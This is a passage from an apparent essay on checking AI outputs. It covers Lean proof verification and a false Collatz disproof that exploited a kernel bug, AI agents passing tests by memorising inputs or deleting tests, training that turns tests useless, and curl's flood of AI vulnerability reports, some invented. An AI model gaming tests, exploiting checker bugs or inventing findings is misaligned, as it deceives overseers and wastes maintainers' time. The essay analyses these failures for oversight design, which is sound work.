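The Lean code also covers less than the 45% figure suggests. Xena counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November Xena reported that people still had not checked this for many papers, though its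 author had no reason to expect failures.

If a kernel has checked a theorem's proof and somebody has read its statement, mathematicians can ignore the source, including how OpenAI trained the model and what it was asked. This helps because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used, according to Leech and colleagues.

For a paper without such a proof, the source matters again. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made no publishable progress on about 3,600. Suppose it had written a wrong proof for each of those. A reviewer who misses 5% of wrong proofs would accept about 180 of them alongside the 372 good results, so about a third of the accepted results would be wrong, whereas the kernel would accept none of the wrong proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's notes on the release as warning that "some of the unformalized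 results could have issues".

A proof checker therefore provides assurance only for the theorems it has checked. If almost half of the papers in a release have Lean code, that doesn't provide partial assurance for the rest.

### A wrong proof with a correct translation

Even when the formal statement is right, the original argument may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

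Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct.

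This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the theorem, because they can rely on the Lean proof. But mathematicians often borrow lemmas, and anyone who borrows the four-derivative bound is using a claim that the Lean theorem does not establish.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They rank the task as harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever finish), which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often AI mistranslates an ordinary paper. A mathematician who wants to trust the written argument still has to review it.

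### A bug in the kernel

The miss rate of a proof checker isn't exactly zero, because its kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep going, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did an out-of-date copy of nanoda, a separately written checker. But the disproof was false and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The Lean team released a fix one hour after it received a report of the bug.

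Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist, concluded in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second checkers have doubtful value. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first missed. De Moura replied that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in Lean and one in nanoda, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. OpenAI then used an AI system to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the system found. This answers much of Paulson's objection, though these bugs were found through a deliberate search.

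Kumar's proof used the one expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect and that the old nanoda accepted. Two unrelated bugs would almost never let the same accidental error through, but an author who searches for a proof that passes both checks can find an error that both miss.

So far this worry is mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. The Lean team has prepared anyway, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Under Breitner's close supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

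Lean's original kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so con-leche is not wholly independent of that kernel. Rechecking with separate kernels also doesn't yet work for the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### What software tests sample

Most software comes with tests instead of a proof. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs. Trying them all at a million a second would take over 500,000 years, so programmers test a small sample.

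A small sample of tests can easily miss a rare fault. A program that fails seven times in 10,000, the average in Knight and Leveson's missile experiment, has an 87% chance of passing the 200 random tests they used.

A proof can cover all inputs at once. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. But someone still has to define "correct". If the definition required only that decompressing a file gives back the original, a program that never made files smaller would meet it.

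Tests are weaker still when the AI system that wrote the program also wrote the tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give the example of a payment service that charges a customer twice when the customer retries a payment that timed out. A coding agent that overlooked this case would neither prevent the double charge nor test for it. An agent that misread the specification could write an incorrect program and incorrect tests that the program passes.

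Sion and April planted 46 faults in three programs and compared tests written by the agent that had built the program with tests written by a separate AI verifier, which did not see the builder's conversation or reasoning. The verifier's tests caught significantly more of the faults, though a few of them required incorrect behaviour. Using a verifier from another company did not increase the number caught, perhaps because models from different companies share many errors. The study covered only three programs, so it can't settle that, but it does support giving little credit for tests that the builder wrote.

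A check can also fail because it tests the wrong property. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, asked AI models for 1,860 plans for testing the security of chip designs. The AI provider's software accepted 1,857 responses as correctly formatted, but only nine met the rules of the system that would run them. Xiao and colleagues traced the gap to their instructions, which omitted a rule about resetting the chip. Their own sample answer also broke that rule. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this result about how well AI writes test plans, but a manager who looked only at the formatting check would have reported a success rate of 99.8%.

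Results from their simple non-AI method show the limits of more testing of the same kind. Of the faults in 124 deliberately broken designs, it detected 36 with 32 steps per test, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128, leaving 46 undetected.

### Twenty attempts at the same test

A test's miss rate usually describes a single attempt, but an AI system can keep trying until something passes. A lucky pass then becomes likely, as it did for the system that tested 20 false hypotheses. If the attempts are independent, the chance grows like this:

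| Wrong attempts | Chance that at least one passes, if m is 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Suppose a coding agent gets 1,000 tasks. It solves 800 at the first attempt and can't solve the other 200 at all. The tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, 800 correct programs and 10 wrong ones pass. With up to 20 attempts per task, the same 800 correct programs and about 128 wrong ones pass. The share of tasks with a passing program rises from 81% to 93%, but all the additional programs are wrong.

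To keep the overall chance of a wrong program passing at 5% after 20 attempts, the tests would have to miss only about one wrong program in 390. That figure assumes the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, so the overall chance could be higher or lower. An agent that repeats the same mistake gains nothing by retrying, but one that reads the error messages can be much more likely to get a wrong program past the tests. For instance, it could write a program that returns the expected answer for each tested input and nothing useful for any other.

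AI agents sometimes pass software tests without meeting the specification. Sion and April cite SpecBench, a benchmark that gives agents a specification and some visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine features. The best agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and some of their programs contained memorised test inputs. The gap between visible and hidden test results grew with the size of the program. In ImpossibleBench, which they also cite, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating, and some agents deleted the tests.

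Training against a check can have the same effect more permanently. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct, 380 are wrong and fail the tests, and 20 are wrong but pass. Its developers then train it to pass the tests. It learns the right solution for half of the 380 failing programs and a trick that satisfies the tests for the other half. It now writes 790 correct programs and 210 wrong ones, all of which pass. Its error rate has fallen from 40% to 21%, but the tests' miss rate has risen from 5% to 100%, even though the tests haven't changed. Users see only the programs that pass, so they now receive 210 wrong ones instead of 20.

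Sion and April recommend that developers keep the final tests hidden from the agent. When a program fails, the agent should see an example of the failure but not the test itself. Each example still reveals something about the tests, so they also recommend limiting the number of rounds. Whoever relies on the result should know how many attempts the agent made.

Retrying does far less damage with a proof checker. No number of failed attempts at a theorem makes the next proof less trustworthy, provided the checker's kernel is sound and the statement stays the same. But if the AI may also reword the statement, it can keep trying until it finds a version that is easy to prove and that a hurried reader would mistake for the original. Somebody should therefore read the statement and lock it before the first attempt.

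## When AI produces more than can be checked

With more computers, a proof checker can handle twice as many proofs. Most other later checks need people, whose *checking capacity* (the number of outputs they can examine properly in a given time) grows slowly. AI can increase the number of outputs much faster, so a check can fail even though the people doing it are as skilled as before.

### Ten items a day

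Suppose a team of reviewers can handle ten items a day on average. Items arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest model of such a queue:

average time from arrival to verdict, in days = 1/(10 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a verdict | Average number of unfinished items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
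| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A queue forms even when the team has time to spare, because reviewers can't use Monday's idle time to check items that arrive on Thursday. As arrivals approach the team's limit of ten a day, quiet periods become too rare to clear the backlog from busy ones. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by two items a day. After 100 days it holds about 200 items, so a new item waits about 20 days.

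A 25% increase in incoming items is enough to give a team a queue that never stops growing, even if the team now gets eight items a day and usually finishes each within half a day.

### Waiting, hurrying and waving things through

An overloaded team can let items wait, spend less time on each, or release some without review. Each of these raises the loss above the 2.2 units per output in the worked example, where 20% of outputs are wrong and a careful check misses 10% of the errors.

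The original formula leaves out the loss from delaying correct outputs, such as when a good drug reaches patients late or a real security flaw stays open. Suppose each day of waiting adds a loss of 0.5 units for a correct output. At eight arrivals a day, the half-day wait adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 units per output. At 9.9 arrivals a day, the 10-day wait adds 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4 units, almost twice the original loss.

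Suppose 20 items a day arrive and the reviewers keep up by halving the time they spend on each. If their miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, the loss becomes 0.2 × (0.3 × 100 + 1) = 6.2. If they instead review ten items carefully and release the other ten unread, the loss is 11.1, as in the earlier case where only half of the outputs were checked. Hurrying is the better choice here unless it makes reviewers miss more than about 55% of errors. It is also the hardest to notice, because every item will be recorded as reviewed.

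The team could also throw the surplus away unread. No errors would get through, but 80% of what it threw away would be correct.

### Reports of bugs that did not exist

curl is a free program and code library that moves data across networks. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and a great many other devices. It is *open source*, so anyone can read its code and report a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Each report is a provisional output, because the *maintainers* who look after the code assess it before they change anything. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has written about this work for years.

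In April 2019 curl started a *bug bounty*, paying for confirmed vulnerabilities reported through the website HackerOne. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) counts 477 reports by October 2024. The maintainers confirmed 73 of them (about 15%) as vulnerabilities and another 92 as ordinary bugs.

Then people began sending in reports that AI had made up. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examines one that describes a nonexistent function and a crash that does not happen. By early July 2025, about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5% had proved genuine, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

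In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) says that curl's security team of seven received three or four reports a week, which is few by later standards. But assessing a report could take anything from hours to several days, and usually involved several members of the team. With 5% of reports confirmed, the team had to assess 20 to find one vulnerability, up from six or seven before.

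curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to invent flaws. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. The early signs were poor, and LWN, a news site about Linux, quotes Stenberg as saying on 4 February that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". By the end of the month, though, the flow had shrunk considerably.

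The maintainers had changed two things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the bounty mattered. HackerOne's figures also showed no comparable rise in reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. The bounty therefore can't fully explain the increase in reports to curl.

### Better reports, and more of them

curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub's reporting tools lacked features it needed. The reports that followed were much better. By late April the maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of made-up reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although AI now had some part in every report.

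But reports also came faster than ever. In April they arrived at about double the 2025 rate, and by late May curl was getting more than one a day. Stenberg was spending almost every day on them and worried about the other maintainers too.

In July 2026 curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to features and documentation they had neglected. Stenberg doubted that the pause had helped attackers, but admitted that nobody could know yet. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported the project's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. If the researcher had found it in early July, the project would not have accepted the report until August.

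So the overload had got worse even though the error rate had fallen. One reason is that AI made good reports as easy to produce as bad ones. Another is that good reports take maintainers more work to handle. They can simply close a report of an imaginary flaw, but for a real one they have to write a fix, work out which versions it affects, publish an advisory and often repair older versions.

Suppose that dismissing a wrong report takes one hour and dealing with a real problem takes six. Under the bounty up to October 2024, about 35% of reports described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, so 20 reports would have taken 7 × 6 + 13 × 1 = 55 hours. In 2026 the share was nearly 60%, so 20 reports would have taken 12 × 6 + 8 × 1 = 80 hours. The workload would have risen by 45% even if the number of reports had stayed the same. The share of positive results that are true is very important to anyone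 who relies on them, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers can keep up.

### Ten reports a day

On 14 October 2026, curl released a version that fixed 24 vulnerabilities, as reported in Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. The project had published nine in all of 2025, according to the annual review in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Then about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the following days, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

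In response, the maintainers announced that from 26 October people should post reports of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub and send only the serious ones privately (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of past submissions were below the serious level. The change lets outsiders help assess and fix the flaws. It also gives attackers more time to exploit them before a fix is released, which Stenberg calls unfortunate but unavoidable.

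On 5 November the project received 45 findings at once from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that it had asked to join. Anthropic had labelled all 45 as vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only five of those (11% of the total) were vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, which explains part of the gap. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November.

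The pressure eased in the week to 21 November, when eight reports arrived and the maintainers confirmed none. But Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* records another 25 findings from the scanner, all of low severity. The maintainers put them off until after a release due the following Wednesday, for which they already had 19 vulnerabilities to publish.

Other projects have similar trouble. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who estimates that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week. By March some were getting hundreds at once, often from people who could not answer questions about what they had sent.

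Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers no longer owe such reports special attention. Maintainers can run the same AI models as anyone else, so the scarce skill is telling which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. This is a fair description of an average report, but the September flaw is a counterexample. An outsider's scanner found it after curl's maintainers had already checked their code with several AI tools.

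### Forty applications from one researcher

Research funders have also had to limit submissions. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, said that some lead researchers had submitted very large numbers of grant applications, in some cases more than 40 in a single round, and that AI might have written some of them. From 25 September 2025, the NIH accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher.

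If three reviewers read each application, 40 applications need 120 readings and six need 18. A cap probably does less harm here than it would at curl, where every real vulnerability is worth fixing and turning away a good report could leave one unfixed. A funder with a fixed budget can't support more projects just because it receives more good applications. The researcher also has a reason to pick the best six, although the experiment in which experts scored research ideas before trying them suggests that people are not very good at this.

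The annual cap on applications per researcher stops extreme cases but not a general rise. If 1,000 researchers each went from two applications a year to four, reviewers would have twice as much to read and nobody would have reached the cap.

### Caps and charges

curl has a cap too. In October it began to allow each contributor only two open *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the code. Stenberg wanted people to get each change right before sending more. The total can still grow if more people contribute, and 2026 was already a record year for that. HMRC could set a firmer limit of 50 Child Benefit enquiries a week because it opened the enquiries itself.

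GitHub also restricted private vulnerability reports in October. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, sees the restrictions as an admission that the traditional process, which relies on human maintainers, doesn't scale. On 30 November, Evans (2026) wrote in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers were using private reporting at record scale. Some of that use may predate the restrictions, but there is no sign in Evans's account that the restrictions solved the problem.

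Unless senders can pick out their best reports, a cap removes good ones along with bad ones. If a project turns away half of its reports at random, it misses about half of the real vulnerabilities they describe. An attacker with the same AI tools may find the ones it misses.

AI findings can cost far less to produce than to review, and charging for submissions would shift the cost of review to the sender. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at an assumed 30 minutes each would cost $128,000. Each finding cost about nine cents to produce, and reviewing it would cost $36. A $36 fee per finding would cover the review, but Stenberg rejected charging for curl reports because international payments and refunds make extra work and a fee could put off people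 with real findings.

A project can instead require effort from reporters. Stenberg asks them for a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the flaw, and a short opening paragraph written by a person. Producing a reproducer used to be difficult but now takes a prompt or two. Reproducers are still useful to the maintainers, but requiring them no longer discourages many people. Requirements of this kind will filter out fewer reports as AI improves.

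### Thousands of findings, 99 reports

The best results so far come from producers who check their own output. In a pilot that GitHub and its parent company Microsoft described in November 2026, an AI model scanned six open-source projects and produced thousands of raw findings. GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that the remaining problems were real and worked out how to fix them. The projects received 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

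By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, according to 商傳媒's Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A maintainer of the image-processing project ImageMagick said that just reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. At 30 minutes each, even 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects 1,000 hours to read, compared with about 50 hours for the 99 reports.

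Microsoft's researchers did the checking that the maintainers would otherwise have had to do, spending about two days on each project. If all seven worked throughout, that was 84 days of work, or a little under one per report. A large company can pay staff to do this, but someone who points an AI agent at a hundred projects for fun has no reason to do it.

A backlog also forms after filtering. Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached users in a release by 15 November. A maintainer of Netty, another of the six projects, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time. All six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund, so an unfunded project might have fixed fewer.

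The same Microsoft laboratory sent 59 reports to the Linux maintainers. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 accepted fixes and 33 CVEs, the public identifiers for confirmed vulnerabilities. The 33 CVEs are 56% of the reports, compared with a rate of 11% for the 45 findings that curl received. Projects differ in what they count as a vulnerability, so the checking may account for only part of the difference.

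A strict filter will discard some real flaws, and attackers can look for those with their own scans, so a random sample of the discarded findings is worth rechecking.

### Reports that come with a fix

In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits began sending patches to open-source projects along with its findings. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 19 projects, including curl, and says that maintainers had accepted 37 patches, with many more on the way. Acceptance is good evidence that a patch was useful, because the maintainers will be responsible for the code afterward.

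AI-written patches are less dependable. Some in curl's batch of 45 were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix. Stenberg still wants patches because he thinks one that gets 80% of the way to a fix saves time.

The finding that the maintainers judged completely wrong had the problem backwards. Its proposed patch would have replaced safe code with code that contained the reported vulnerability. A maintainer who was behind with the queue and trusted the patch would have introduced that vulnerability into the program. A proposed fix is also an AI output, so it needs its own check.

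### Sorting by machine

Software could also sort reports before a person reads them. Some of this is mechanical, such as running a reproducer to see whether the program crashes, or spotting duplicates, which are common because many reporters use the same tools.

In Stenberg's experience, AI is good at finding bugs but still weak at deciding which ones are vulnerabilities, as the batch of 45 suggests. A model used to sort reports might overrate the same findings if it is built on similar technology. A project that wants to use one should first test it on old reports with known verdicts.

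Even a rough sort is valuable if it gets urgent items to the front. Suppose one item a day is urgent and the ten-a-day team stops other work to check it. The average time to a verdict on that item is about 1/(10 − 1), or one ninth, of a day, however many other items are waiting. The curl team confirmed the September flaw within hours while badly overloaded. Sorting does not shorten the rest of the queue, and it protects users only if the person or machine doing it recognises the urgent item.

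### More hands and faster checks

AI also helps people check. curl's maintainers read every proposed change themselves and also run AI reviewers, which often find another problem or two after the people can find no more. In May, Stenberg estimated that AI scanners had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

It has also brought in helpers. By 21 November, more than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, the most in any year, and five of the newcomers had each made at least ten changes. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, thinks many of them had help from AI. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing other people's work but thinks this is good for the project in the long run.

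A little extra capacity can shorten a queue a lot. At 9.5 arrivals a day, raising a team's capacity from ten items a day to 11 cuts the average time to a verdict from two days to 16 hours. If AI doubled both arrivals and capacity, to 19 and 20 a day, the average time would fall from two days to one. The optimists therefore only need AI to help checkers about as much as it helps producers.

Proof checking may already meet that condition, since computers do most of the checking, as they did for many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The evidence for ordinary software is ambiguous. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* reports that the number of pull requests merged on the site had nearly doubled in a year. This could mean that AI is helping maintainers check more changes, or that they are checking each one less carefully.

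The number of vulnerability reports could also fall on its own. Many of the flaws that AI finds are old, so fixing them leaves fewer to report. Stenberg expects the reports to slow eventually, although new features and even bug fixes keep adding flaws.

Until then, AI can raise capacity only so far, because people still do part of each check themselves. Suppose an average report takes four hours, and three of those go to reading it, reproducing the problem and drafting a fix. If AI did all of that instantly and a maintainer still spent an hour deciding, the team could handle four times as many reports. That would almost have been enough for curl's quiet week in November, when reports came in at about five times the average rate up to October 2024. In late October, they came in at ten a day, about 40 times that average.

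## Setting the level of assurance for a given output

By October 2026 curl's maintainers could no longer give every report the same care, so they reserved private handling for the serious ones. People who oversee an AI system must similarly decide how much evidence to demand before passing its outputs on. They could apply the same scrutiny to every output, relax it for anything labelled a hypothesis, or relax it only where someone has shown how well the later check performs.

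### Equal scrutiny, a label or a measured check

The case for equal scrutiny is that nobody can evade it. People can start treating a lead as an accepted fact without noticing, as sometimes happens with AlphaFold's protein structures. Under equal scrutiny, somebody has already done the necessary checks by then. The overseer also doesn't need to know anything about the later check, which may not exist yet.

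Additional review slows research. Suppose the antibiotic team had reviewed each of its 24 molecules before making them, and had rejected half of the 17 that failed and none of the seven that worked. The team would have avoided making and testing eight or nine molecules. The 24 reviews would have saved effort overall only if each took less than about a third as much effort as making and testing a molecule. If the team had also rejected one of the seven working molecules at random, it would have had a two-in-seven chance of losing one of the two that went on to reduce infections in mice.

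Giving every output equal scrutiny also takes time away from the outputs that need it most. Suppose an hour of extra work cuts an output's chance of being wrong from 20% to 10%. In the worked example, a missed error is a loss of 100 units, testing a wrong output is a loss of 1, and the check misses 10% of errors. An hour spent on an output that faces this check saves 0.1 × (1 + 0.1 × 100) = 1.1 units. An hour spent on a final decision, with no check to follow, saves 0.1 × 100 = 10 units.

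Giving lighter scrutiny to anything labelled a hypothesis avoids both problems and is easy to run, but the label doesn't improve the later test or ensure that anyone carries it out. Researchers can apply the label on the first day, before anybody knows how good the later tests will be, and they don't have to defend an odd idea before trying it. This works well in drug discovery, where the law requires trials and the developer pays for the failures. But HMRC stopped families' benefits even though the Home Office had told it that Home Office travel records were only a starting point for enquiries. In the worked example, the loss per output rises from 2.2 units to 20 if nobody carries out the check, even if the outputs are labelled hypotheses.

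Giving credit only for a later check whose performance is known ties the scrutiny to what reduces the loss. But someone has to measure that performance, and a small laboratory or a new field may have no good way to do it. Promising work could stall while people study the check instead of using it.

I expect this to matter less than it seems, because measurement is worth the trouble only where a missed error does serious harm. If a missed error causes a loss of 5 units instead of 100, and testing a wrong output causes a loss of 0.5, an overseer who will tolerate a loss of 1 unit per output can accept an error rate of 18% even if the check catches nothing. A lot of early research is like this, since a wrong idea does little harm beyond wasting some laboratory time. A label is good enough for such work, but the overseer should ask for the measurement where errors could do serious harm.

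### The highest acceptable error rate

Let T be the largest loss per output that the overseer will tolerate. Setting p(mH + k) equal to T and rearranging gives:

highest acceptable error rate, p = T/(mH + k)

With T = 1, H = 100 and k = 1, the results are:

| Miss rate of the check | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% |

A mediocre check only slightly reduces the assurance an output needs. If it misses half of all errors, the developers still have to get the system's error rate down to 2.0%, compared with 1.0% if there were no check.

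Even a perfect check can't raise the acceptable error rate above T/k. If half of the harm occurs while people wait for the check, k becomes 51, and the system may be wrong at most 2.0% of the time.

Higher volume lowers the acceptable error rate by reducing T, and lowers it further if the extra work causes reviewers to miss more errors. Suppose an agency can tolerate a total loss of 1,000 units a week. If its system produces 1,000 outputs a week, T is 1. If it produces 2,000, T is 0.5, and the acceptable error rate falls from 9.1% to 4.5%. If reviewers also miss 30% of errors instead of 10%, the acceptable rate falls to 0.5/31, or 1.6%, which is less than a fifth of the original rate.

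In a research programme, twice as many candidates should bring twice as many discoveries if the new candidates are as good as the old ones. Accepting twice the total loss then seems fair, provided the people who bear the losses also get the benefits. In that case T stays at 1, but overload still cuts the acceptable error rate to 1/31, or 3.2%.

### Planting known errors

The formula needs a value for m, which a check's own records can't supply. An overseer can estimate it by taking outputs they know are correct, adding errors, mixing them into the normal work and counting how many the check lets through. They keep a list of the altered outputs so they can remove any that get through. Reviewers shouldn't know which outputs have been altered, and the altered ones should arrive at busy times as well as quiet ones. The overseer also has to count the correct outputs that the check rejects, since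 a reviewer who rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero.

If a check's true miss rate were 10%, it would catch all of 30 planted errors only 0.9^30, or 4.2%, of the time. So if none of 30 planted errors gets through, miss rates above about 10% are unlikely. The table gives the highest miss rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time, and the error rate that an overseer could then accept, with T, H and k as before:

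| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None planted | 100% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50% |

A single miss among the 30 would raise the highest plausible miss rate to about 15%. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each file would need 15 hours to check 30 planted errors, which is a modest amount of work for raising the acceptable error rate more than ninefold. All of this assumes that planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones.

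### Mutants

Programmers plant errors on a large scale in *mutation testing*. Software makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The share of mutants that the program's tests detect is the *mutation score*, so a score of 90% means a miss rate of 10% for this kind of fault. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could detect them, and an overseer who counts them as misses will underestimate the tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are of this kind.

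Just, Jalali and colleagues (*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants, meaning roughly that tests good enough to catch the mutants would also catch the fault. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all, which Just and colleagues consider an inherent limit of the method. Tests that catch every mutant could therefore still miss many real faults.

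Larger test sets catch more mutants and more real faults, which can make mutation scores and real fault detection look more closely related than they are. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) compared test sets of the same size and found a weak correlation, although the sets with the highest mutation scores did find significantly more real faults. Mutants seem to be better for improving tests than for estimating how many real faults the tests miss.

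The results for tests written by AI are more encouraging, with one large exception. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined over 100,000 tests by 11 models. When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, with a correlation of up to 0.86 across models. (Among tests by the same model, the link was weak.)

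The exception is code that already contains the bug. Mutation testing starts from tests that the program passes, so it excludes any test that exposes the existing bug. In one case, a model saw a faulty function that treated two identical pieces of text as different because the program stored them in different ways. The model took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. Such a test might catch many mutants, but it would fail if someone fixed the bug. An overseer therefore can't use a mutation score to decide how much to trust tests that an AI system wrote from its own unverified code.

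### Guns that aren't in the bag

Airports test baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Earlier studies had reported about 80% and 90%. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

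The projected images also give screeners feedback and make threats appear more often, which should help them notice real ones. An airport that measured its screeners this way and then switched the software off would lose that benefit, and its old figures would probably overstate how well its screeners perform.

Some of the images look fake. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of them and judged that about 34% of the images at the airport had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. If screeners had caught every flawed or unrealistic image, their miss rate for the realistic ones would be about 18%, rather than the 12% for all images.

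### Easy errors and hard ones

People who plant errors can easily make them too simple. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes planting errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that it did not separate good reviewers from bad ones, and stopping there would have given the reviewers far too much credit. Litvak then made harder errors, partly by deleting information that a reader would need, such as how the researchers calculated their main measure. Of the final 100 errors, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions.

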